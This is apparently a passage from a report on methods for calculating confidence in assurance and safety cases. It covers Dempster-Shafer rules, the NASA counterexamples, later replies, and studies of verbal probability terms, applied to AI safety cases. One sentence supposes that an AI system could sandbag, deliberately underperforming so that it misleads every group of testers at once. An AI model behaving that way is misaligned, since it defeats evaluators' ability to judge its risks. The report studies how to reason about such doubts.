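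The doctors' reports are compatible only if the patient has a brain tumour, and the mass for that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.99 as contradictory and scales 0.01 up to 1. The conclusion is that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought this unlikely.

Defenders can reply that the conclusion follows from what the doctors said. One gave no mass to concussion and the other gave none to meningitis. If both were right to rule these out, only a tumour is left. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the three conditions and treated the doctors' figures as independent evidence would reach the same result.

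On this view, the error was to treat both doctors as completely reliable. Suppose the reviewer allows for mistakes by first leaving 10% of each doctor's mass uncommitted, a step called discounting. Dempster's rule then reduces belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.13, and gives about 0.41 each to meningitis and concussion, with 0.05 uncommitted.

Critics do not accept discounting as a general solution. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that analysts should not use it to repair a result after seeing that the result is absurd, and that both sources may be equally reliable.

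*Infinite classes of counter-examples* adds that analysts have no theory for judging beforehand whether to trust the rule's result. The objection is weaker against reviewers who discount all their sources before combining them, though they still have to decide how much to discount.

Rolf Haenni defended the rule in 2005. R Project's *Zadeh Example* draws on his reply to rework the example, and reaches the sensible conclusion that meningitis or concussion is favoured over a tumour by 50 to 1. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, argues that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original.

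A similar problem can arise with only two outcomes. If one reviewer is completely certain that tests carry over and another has a disbelief of 0.99, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1, and the sceptic has no effect. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticises what it calls the rule's "dictatorial power". Evidence can't change a Bayesian's starting probability of 100% either, so reviewers using either method should avoid complete certainty about an assumption.

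### Rival rules and shared evidence

Researchers have proposed many other ways to handle conflict. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on the example of the two doctors, and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* gives the result for a rule that Philippe Smets proposed.

| Rule | Mass on tumour | Where the conflicting 0.99 goes |
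|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | Discarded, and the rest scaled up |
| Yager | 0.01 | Uncommitted among all three conditions |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01 | 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.09 to each of the other pairs |
| Smets | 0.01 | To the possibility that none of the three is correct |

Bloomfield and Rushby see the number of rival rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. The theory's defenders can answer that different situations call for different rules. Herd and colleagues, for example, recommend cumulative fusion, which adds up the evidence behind two opinions, when the sources are independent, and averaging fusion when they are not.

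The choice can matter even when reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers both hold the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) about the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, with a base rate of 0.5.

| Rule | Combined opinion | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging fusion | (0.600, 0.100, 0.300) | 75% |
| Cumulative fusion | (0.706, 0.118, 0.176) | 79% |
| Dempster's rule | (0.818, 0.080, 0.102) | 87% |

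If both reviewers read the same test logs, the second opinion adds no evidence and 75% is the right answer. Cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule would count the logs twice. If the reviewers examined separate evidence, averaging would waste half of it. In practice, the evidence about an AI system often overlaps in part, because different tests use the same model, tasks or scoring software. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent for this reason, and leave it to future work to treat the problem systematically.

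*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule to dependent sources, but the analyst has to specify how the sources are related. Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian network required the same kind of information, so leaving some belief uncommitted does not avoid the problem of dependence.

### Weighing evidence and checking logic

Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster-Shafer theory is plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim, but poor at representing the logical reasoning that connects higher-level claims. They say its users try to check the logic, deal with objections, and measure the strength of the argument all at once. Assurance 2.0 separates these tasks, and reviewers resolve objections before they calculate confidence, so they have little use for a measure of disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the theory adds nothing of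 value to their method.

A defender could reply that the opinions Herd and colleagues attach to each link show how much doubt remains about it. Disbelief is also useful after release, when new evidence against a claim can arrive. But Bloomfield and Rushby can represent doubt about a link with a probability for its sideclaim, so they don't need a different theory for that purpose.

Their objection is weaker against using an opinion for a single assumption. No logical steps lead up to an assumption, and a reviewer could use subjective logic for it without using it for the whole case. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, by contrast, concern methods that calculate confidence for a whole argument.

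### Turning an interval into a decision

Bayesians object that a decision eventually requires one figure. Suppose a release is worthwhile only if the evaluation-to-deployment assumption is at least 80% likely to be true. Reviewer A's belief is 0.6 and plausibility is 0.9, so the threshold lies between them. The reviewer would refuse the release using belief alone and approve it using plausibility alone. Using the projected probability, they would refuse it at a base rate of 0.5, which gives 75%, and approve it at a base rate of 0.9, which gives 87%.

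In this case the interval only postpones the choice of a prior. It still helps the decision-maker by showing that the evidence does not settle the matter and that more evidence could change the decision. If the threshold were 50% or 95%, the whole interval would be on one side of it and nobody would need to choose a base rate.

Belief also cannot serve as a fair betting price. Reviewer A has a belief of 0.6 that the assumption is true and 0.1 that it is false. If the reviewer sold a $1 bet on each at those prices, they would receive 70 cents and have to pay out $1 whatever happened. To avoid this Dutch book, the reviewer can use belief as their maximum buying price and plausibility as their minimum selling price. They would then buy a bet on the assumption for up to 60 cents, sell one for at least 90 cents, and otherwise decline. A reviewer can decline a bet, but a developer has to either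 release a system or hold it back.

### Imprecise probability

Some Bayesians also use intervals, but interpret them as sets of ordinary probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. A reviewer who cannot justify a single figure for the assumption might consider every probability from 60% to 90%. For a claim that is either true or false, this range looks the same as a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9. Conservative Bayesian inference also uses a set of priors.

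When new evidence arrives, someone who uses imprecise probability updates every figure in the set by Bayes' theorem and does not need Dempster's rule. If a new result is three times as likely when the assumption is true as when it is false, a probability of 60% rises to about 82% and one of 90% rises to about 96%.

If the set of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%, representing complete ignorance, it stays that wide after any evidence short of proof, because Bayes' theorem cannot move a probability of 0 or 1. Dempster-Shafer theory handles complete ignorance better. If a reviewer starts with all belief uncommitted and then hears from the auditor, who has a 60% chance of having checked properly, the reviewer's belief becomes 0.6.

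A Bayesian can avoid this problem by starting with a slightly narrower set, such as 1% to 99%. Ten independent results, each three times as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false, would raise the lower end from 1% to about 99.8%. Repeating the same tests would not give ten independent results.

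## Whether calculated confidence figures can be trusted

A developer who has a confidence figure for every assumption and piece of evidence can combine these figures, step by step, into one for the top claim, a process called propagation. A regulator might rely on the result when deciding whether a system can go into service. But the result can be badly wrong even if every input is reasonable, because the arithmetic may not suit the argument.

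In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway said they knew of little evidence that any method for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used it.

### How the NASA study tested the methods

Graydon and Holloway found twelve methods in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages. They tried to include every method they could find, but did not search systematically.

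In most of the papers, the researchers defended their method by applying it to a small example and getting a plausible figure. Graydon and Holloway thought this proved little, because an engineer needs to know that a method gives the right answer in most cases like the one at hand, and a single example cannot show that. They therefore put the burden of proof on the people who propose a method. Without good evidence that a method works, they argued, engineers should not use it to decide whether to deploy a critical system, even if nobody has found a fault in the method.

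Graydon and Holloway looked for faults because a single counterexample shows that a method sometimes fails. Anyone who claims that the method still works well on average then needs experiments or historical studies to prove it. For each method, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed a few details, such as the number of hazards or the strength of one piece of evidence. Where they could, they kept the original rules and weights so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method.

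Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from nine of the twelve papers. They could not test the other three, because two had no worked example that they could reproduce and the example in the third was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

### Strong evidence that hides weak evidence

In six of the nine methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for others. One of these, by Ayoub and colleagues, divides the assessment of each piece of evidence into sufficient, insufficient and uncertain shares. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. The evidence that engineers have eliminated the first 20 scores 0.80 for sufficiency, and the evidence that the last hazard is rare enough scores 0.815. The method averages these scores, so the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard also scores about 0.80.

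Suppose the evidence for one of the eliminated hazards then collapses, and its score falls to 0.05 for sufficiency and rises to 0.90 for insufficiency. The average becomes

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

The method would still accept the argument, because 0.765 is far above the remaining uncertainty of about 0.10. Yet the engineers have good reason to think that one hazard is uncontrolled. Engineers normally investigate a failed test before deciding to accept the failure. Graydon and Holloway worried that engineers could use a high overall figure as an excuse to skip the investigation.

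A method by Zeng and colleagues, which uses a modified version of Dempster's rule, has the same weakness. Graydon and Holloway applied it to engine software with four safety requirements. When confidence was very high for three requirements and very low for the fourth, the method assigned 97.3% of the belief to "very high" confidence in the top claim, compared with 98.8% when the evidence for all four was strong.

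An AI developer could make the same mistake by averaging a system's results over 20 kinds of attack task. If the system fails 19 and solves one, the average is still low, although one kind of attack may be enough to do serious harm.

### Results that depend on how hazards are divided

Engineers have some freedom in how they list hazards. They can treat a fire in the left engine and a fire in the right engine as two hazards or as one. If they control the fires in the same way and have the same evidence, the choice should make little difference to anyone's confidence in the aircraft, but it greatly changed the confidence figures calculated with three of the methods.

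Yamamoto's method uses weighted averages to score claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). Graydon and Holloway tested it by giving one hazard poor evidence and the others excellent evidence. The top claim scored 1.85 ("strongly satisfied") when they listed nine of the hazards with excellent evidence separately, but 1.25 ("satisfied") when they listed the same nine as a single hazard. The score therefore depends on how the hazards are grouped, and Baconian counts have the same problem.

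Graydon and Holloway report an even larger change for the method of Ayoub and colleagues, but they seem to have made an arithmetical mistake. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, which left three, and reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079. That is the sum of the three remaining scores divided by 21. Dividing by 3 gives

(0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555.

A fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still too large for a change in wording. But uncertainty would be only about 0.075, not the 0.868 they reported, so their conclusion that the method would now reject the argument does not follow.

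Every reviewed paper that gave weights for an argument over hazards used equal ones, and none explained how to choose them. Equal weights make sense only if every hazard matters equally, which is rare.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

The other three methods also had faults. Zhao and colleagues used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in the argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This argument assumes that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in that assumption.

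| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident in a safety claim that relies on it. The results fit a simple formula. If d is the doubt about the list, calculated confidence is

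0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × d).

Even if d is 1, this gives 86.4%, because a table of probabilities inside the network makes the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate when the list of hazards is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues called the table's figures "very arbitrary". The network is supposed to show whether the safety claim is justified, and an incomplete list undermines that justification, even though the system may still be safe.

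The hazard list is closely related to the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, since both concern what the engineers or testers may have missed. A developer who used this network for an AI system could have almost no trust that test results carry over to deployment and still report 86% confidence.

A 1999 manual from the SERENE project recommends a network with one variable for how often a system fails and another for how severe the failures are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems, each with four ways to fail and the same set of frequencies and severities. In the good system, the worst failure was one of the rarest, while in the bad system it was the most common. The expected harm, which is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its severity, is about 1 for the good system and about 1,000,000 for the bad one. The network gives both the same safety rating because it does not record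 which frequency belongs to which severity.

The remaining method, by Nair and colleagues, uses a questionnaire to assess evidence. Its questions about a hazard log include whether a different person checked it, whether there are workshop attendance records, and whether there is information about staff competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers who checked each other's work. They could score very well, because a record of their incompetence counts as information about their competence.

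### The evidence that the methods work

Researchers had collected empirical evidence for only two of the twelve methods. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and then asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral.

This is weak support, even though nobody disagreed. People who have just watched a presentation may give the answer they think the researchers want, and the papers describe no attempt to prevent this. More fundamentally, the experts had no data on the method's accuracy, so they could only guess. A method can look sensible in a presentation and still give bad results when analysts choose the weights.

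Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 master's students, who judged how strongly various premises supported a conclusion. On a five-point scale, the students' answers typically differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When the students repeated an assessment, their new answers differed from their old ones by nearly as much, 0.62 to 1.03 points.

Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging. But Cyra and Górski used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it, and did not say whether they corrected for this. Agreement with the students also does not show that the method is accurate, since the students may have judged the arguments badly.

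### Choosing a rule for each step

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby replied that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that nobody should have accepted. In their method, reviewers calculate confidence only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and resolved the objections to it. Bloomfield and Rushby also now choose a rule for each step according to how its subclaims support the claim above, instead of using one rule for every argument.

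The choice of method for combining confidence figures matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and combine them in seven ways.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All three must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | All three must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
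| Conditional chain | All three must be true, and each depends on the ones before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Average | Each covers an equal and separate share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Largest figure | The strongest already removes every doubt that the others remove | max(0.90, 0.85, 0.80) | 0.90 |
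| Product of doubts | Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. (For the weighted average, the sum printed in their report swaps the last two confidence figures and would give 0.86. The table uses the order that produces their stated result.)

The evaluation-to-deployment assumption shows how the lowest figures arise, because it holds only if all three of its parts are true. Suppose a reviewer has confidence of 0.90 that testers brought out the system's full ability, 0.85 that the tasks cover the uses that matter, and 0.80 that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. In the worst case, the doubts never overlap, so they add up to 0.45 and leave confidence of 0.55 in the whole assumption. If the parts are independent, that confidence is the product of the three figures,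 0.612.

The parts may also be linked. Testers who are good enough to bring out the system's full ability are probably also good at choosing tasks. If the reviewer learned that the first part was true, their confidence in the second might rise from 0.85 to 0.89. If they learned that both were true, their confidence in the third might rise from 0.80 to 0.95. Multiplying their confidence in the first part by 0.89 and 0.95 gives 0.761.

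An average suits a different kind of step, in which each subclaim covers a separate share of the risk. Suppose the three subclaims each say that the system cannot help with one kind of cyber attack, and each kind makes up a third of the risk. The average of 0.85 is then the reviewer's confidence that the system cannot help with whichever kind an attacker tries. If the first kind, which has the higher figure, makes up half the risk, the weighted average rises to 0.865.

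The product of doubts applies when several lines of evidence support the same claim. For example, automated tests, expert attackers and a trial with unskilled users might each suggest that the system cannot help with a serious attack, but leave doubts of 10%, 15% and 20%. The claim remains in doubt only if all three doubts are justified. If the doubts are independent, the probability of that is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.3%. Guiochet and colleagues used the same arithmetic to combine two independent lines of evidence, although they started from Dempster-Shafer theory.

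Independence is a strong condition here because a sandbagging system may mislead all three groups at once, which would make the three doubts largely the same doubt. The largest single figure, 0.90, would be a safer estimate. Littlewood and Wright's two linked lines of evidence likewise left more doubt than independent ones would have.

The inputs also mean different things under different rules. For the product, 0.90 is confidence in one of several conditions that must all be true, whereas for the product of doubts, it is confidence in the whole claim based on one line of evidence. An analyst who confused the two could report 99.7% confidence in the evaluation-to-deployment assumption when the figures justify between 55% and 76%.

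Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network by hand for each step with more complicated connections. Software cannot derive one from the argument, because the diagram of an assurance case does not show how its subclaims depend on each other.

### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Whatever rule they use, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim:

confidence in the claim = combined confidence in the subclaims × confidence in the sideclaim.

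They do this because the subclaims support the claim only if the sideclaim is true. Strictly, the first term should be confidence in the subclaims given that the sideclaim is true, but they expect this condition to make no difference in most cases. For instance, the accuracy of the test logs usually doesn't depend on whether the tasks resemble real attacks. If the condition does make a difference, the analyst has to estimate the conditional figure.

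This stops strong evidence from hiding a weak assumption. Suppose three lines of testing give 0.997, and the sideclaim is that the results carry over to deployment, with confidence of 0.612. Confidence in the claim is then

0.997 × 0.612 ≈ 0.61.

More tests of the same kind could add at most 0.002 to this figure. The developer can raise it much further only by finding better reasons to believe the assumption.

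The multiplication also treats the claim as having no support if the sideclaim is false. This is reasonable, if cautious, when the sideclaim links tests to deployment, because tests that do not carry over give little evidence about real use. It is too harsh for some other sideclaims. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the two doubts together raises the confidence to 99.5%. But they are only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, so they multiply by 0.9 and get about 89.5%.

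That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a second piece of good evidence has reduced confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say the figure indicates that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But if the two methods turned out to overlap completely, their own rule for that situation would give 95%, not zero. Including this possibility gives

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

So the new method can also produce an implausible figure, though an easily corrected one.

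### How well the reply works

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply deals with the most extreme counterexamples. A reviewer with 0.1% confidence that a hazard list is complete will not judge it complete, so the argument fails before anyone calculates a confidence figure. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the 0.1% as 0.01%, but Graydon and Holloway used 0.1%.) Their calculation also gives more sensible results than the original network. With 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards, it gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. If someone skipped the soundness check and used 0.1%, it would give 0.09%.

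The reply is less convincing for moderate doubts, because Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how confident a reviewer must be to judge a subclaim true. Nobody would accept 0.1%, but it is harder to decide whether 70% is enough. Two careful reviewers could also apply the standard of indefeasibility differently to the same evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's report includes a calculation for a trial AI safety case with one subclaim at 48%, but does not discuss whether that subclaim would have passed the soundness check.

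Suppose 20 hazards carry equal risk, and reviewers are 99% confident that engineers have controlled 19 of them and 70% confident about the last. If the reviewers accept all 20 subclaims, the average is

(19 × 0.99 + 0.70) / 20 ≈ 0.976.

The weak subclaim barely affects the result, as in the NASA counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They rely on the soundness check to catch such a subclaim.

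The average is also the wrong figure for some top claims. It can represent confidence that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises next, but many safety cases make the stronger claim that engineers have controlled every hazard. That claim cannot be more probable than its least probable subclaim, which is 70%, and its probability is about 58% if the 20 subclaims are independent. Using the average for it is incoherent, because anyone who bet at these probabilities could be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

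Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also calculating the product or the sum of doubts as a warning, because one weak subclaim changes both sharply. In this example, the sum of doubts gives 51%. A reviewer who saw the gap between 51% and 97.6% would know to look for the weak subclaim.

They are too quick to dismiss the problem of dividing hazards. In their example, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because splitting a set of tests into ten parts should lower confidence in each part. That is true of tests, but engineers might verify ten hazards separately and be 95% confident about each.

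Their weighted average provides a better answer. If the original subclaim covered half the risk, each of the ten new ones should cover 5% of it. The result is then

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725,

exactly as before. The division of hazards makes no difference as long as the weights follow the risk. But someone has to estimate how the risk is distributed, and for a new kind of AI system there may be little evidence to go on.

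### A model built to pass the tests

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) had already responded to the NASA counterexamples with a new Bayesian model. The paper blames some of the strange results on the older networks' requirement that analysts estimate how probable a conclusion is when one of its premises is false. Analysts can rarely estimate this well. The new model avoids the need for this estimate by calculating only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, which leaves out the possibility that the conclusion is true despite a false premise.

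They tested the model on variations of a small safety case.

| Situation | Lower limit of belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| Two hazards, strong evidence for both | 0.81 |
| Twenty hazards, strong evidence for all | 0.56 |
| Twenty hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| Two hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |
| Twenty hazards, little confidence that the list is complete | 0.063 |

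Other evidence no longer hides missing evidence, and an unreliable hazard list now affects the result. How analysts divide the hazards also makes little difference when evidence is missing, since the belief is very low in both cases.

The number of hazards makes more difference when nothing is missing. Belief then falls from 0.81 to 0.56, because each extra hazard multiplies it by about 0.98. Nešić and colleagues think this is realistic because a system with 20 imperfectly controlled hazards deserves less confidence than a system with two. That reasoning holds if the extra hazards are new, but the fall is unjustified if an analyst has only split an existing hazard into smaller ones and given each the same belief as the original.

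These results mainly show that the model does what its designers intended. They represented missing evidence by setting one belief to 0.1, and in this kind of model, belief in the top claim must then fall roughly tenfold. They also chose several inputs so that the original example would give about the same figure as in the NASA study. If an analyst wrongly entered 0.9 instead of 0.1, the answer would be wrong even though the calculation was consistent.

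Graydon and Holloway complained that few of the twelve methods came with a clear rule for making a decision. Without one, nobody can tell whether 80% confidence is ample or far too low. Nešić and colleagues also leave open how high the final figure has to be for a reviewer to accept the claim. They expect the threshold to vary between companies and systems, and suggest starting from the figure for a system that people already know to be safe. For frontier AI, it is unclear which system that could be.

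Stronger validation would involve people using a method. Graydon and Holloway suggested three kinds of test:

- Several analysts could assess the same argument. If their figures differ widely, the method is not measuring confidence. Agreement would not be enough, since a method that always reports "medium" is perfectly repeatable.
- Analysts could assess different but acceptable arguments about the same system, which should produce similar figures.
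- Researchers could compare past confidence figures with later accidents. This would be the most informative test, but it is hard to do because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

Nešić and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, tested their methods by reworking examples. Graydon and Holloway had said in their NASA study that this could not show that a method works in practice. The newer methods have answered many of the specific counterexamples, but they have not met the burden of proof that Graydon and Holloway set.

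### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that engineers could apply some of the methods to a full-sized argument. Each step of an argument requires 12 variables, nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities in the network of Zhao and colleagues. A large case might have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence.

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, June 2026) estimates how much work three such methods take. Diemert and Weber counted the decisions an analyst would have to make in a simplified argument with about 350 parts, close to the average of six published cases. They assumed that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds. For typical use, they also assumed that software supplies sensible defaults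 for four out of five steps.

| Method | Decisions in typical use | Hours in typical use | Decisions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

If these figures are roughly right, effort alone is a poor reason to reject the methods, since two or three days is little compared with the work of building a safety case. But Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations. Certus is also their own method, and by their estimate it takes only an hour less than the Bayesian network.

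Most of the total time comes from the guess that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes. At that rate, the model's 132 pieces of evidence take 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because it needs two judgements about each piece of evidence, each counted as five minutes. An analyst who has just read a test report to make one judgement would probably need much less time for the other.

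An assessor may need only five minutes to confirm that somebody approved a document. Deciding how likely an AI system's test results are to carry over to deployment takes longer, and the assessor could easily spend more than 14 hours on that assumption alone.

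## Whether people can give meaningful probabilities for one-off assumptions

Calculated confidence can be no better than the probabilities that go into it. A reviewer who writes "90%" beside an assumption helps a decision-maker only if assumptions the reviewer rates at 90% turn out to be true more often than those rated at 70%. But an assumption about a new AI system has no record of similar cases to check this against, and a single outcome cannot show whether 90% was a better figure than 70%.

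The check is easy with many outcomes. Suppose reviewers eventually learn which of 100 assumptions were true, and 90 were. One expert had given every assumption 90%. Another had given 95% to 80 of them, of which 76 were true, and 70% to the other 20, of which 14 were true. Both experts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the claims they rate at a given percentage are true that percentage of the time, but only the second expert's figures help reviewers decide which assumptions to worry about.

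The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with a true claim counting as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The first expert scores 0.09 and the second 0.08.

Many people doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on which events we group it with, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain. For the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, the group could be all of one developer's earlier systems, or every system that failed a set of cyber-attack tasks, and these might suggest quite different probabilities. Experiments on similar problems can show how well people choose between such groups, which philosophy is unlikely to settle.

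### What readers take from probability words

If numbers are hard to justify, a developer could write "very likely" instead, but both readers and writers disagree about what such phrases mean.

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, said about 65%, which surprised the official because he and his colleagues had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members and found that they had worked on the sentence together without noticing that they disagreed about the odds, with answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

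Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. He first tried 11 grades, but decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. Although he strongly supported clear odds, he thought analysts sometimes could not estimate them, and he reserved the word "possible" for important matters on which the evidence was too thin to give any.

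Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, and Kent reluctantly agreed. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

Kent's scale is also coarse where a safety case most needs detail. "Almost certain" covers probabilities from 87% to 99%, so an assumption given that label could have anywhere from a 1% to a 13% chance of being false.

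The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a similar scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the scientists meant. One group could look up the official definitions, while another never saw them.

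| Phrase and official meaning | Readers whose whole range fitted the definition, without seeing it | With the definitions available |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, because a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. Some sentences were also confusing, because two of the three that used "unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "unlikely that there has not been". But the readers' single best estimates also often fell outside the official ranges, and consistently erred towards 50%.

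A later study with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries found the same pattern. According to Fordham University, where the lead researcher worked, most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Printing the numerical range next to a phrase considerably increased the share of readers who understood it as the scientists intended, and doubled that share for the most extreme phrases.

Better definitions also help. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) matched phrases to the ranges people agreed on most, and this scale worked better than the IPCC's. But in both studies the improvement came from linking the words more closely to numbers.

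Professionals have similar difficulties. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of 12 people who might belong to an insurgent group. The link to each person was labelled with an English phrase such as "roughly even chance", and participants estimated the probability that the person was a member. In other versions, the links varied in darkness or thickness instead. Participants disagreed about the phrases as much as they did about shades of grey. Four of the phrases appeared twice, and participants did not always give the same phrase the same probability. Some of this variation may come from participants reading in a second language.

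Words also make it harder to combine several judgements, as a reviewer of an assurance case must. In the four experiments of *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Both intelligence analysts and other people were more accurate with single figures than with phrases. They were no more accurate with ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" than with phrases, which is a practical drawback of belief intervals unless software does the arithmetic.

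All these studies concern communication. They show that readers often misjudge the probability a writer had in mind, but they don't establish that the writer's probability was meaningful.

### How much accuracy rounding destroys

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether the fine detail in people's probability estimates is meaningful. They used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

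They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and measured how much this worsened its Brier score. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. If forecasters' finer distinctions were noise, rounding would not worsen the scores and might improve them. The table gives the median increase in error.

| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence terms | Seven equal categories | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
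|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Superforecasters were the 2% of participants with the best results each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If someone forecasts 99% for an event that happens, the Brier score is 0.0001. With only two categories, the forecast is rounded to 75%, the midpoint of the upper one, and the score rises to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high but still quite good.

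The result is a reason not to record assumptions only as "accepted" or "not accepted", which is close to using two categories. With seven well-chosen terms, however, most forecasters lost less than 1% in accuracy. A developer who dislikes percentages could therefore use a scale of defined phrases and lose little accuracy, provided that readers interpret the phrases as intended.

The findings are less encouraging near certainty, where most safety assumptions need to be. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast above about 86% to 93%, the middle of the top category, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%. The median improved by 7.5% on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. But rounding made superforecasters' Brier scores worse by a median of 32%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with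 very rare events. The published figures support this for superforecasters, but not for the typical participant.

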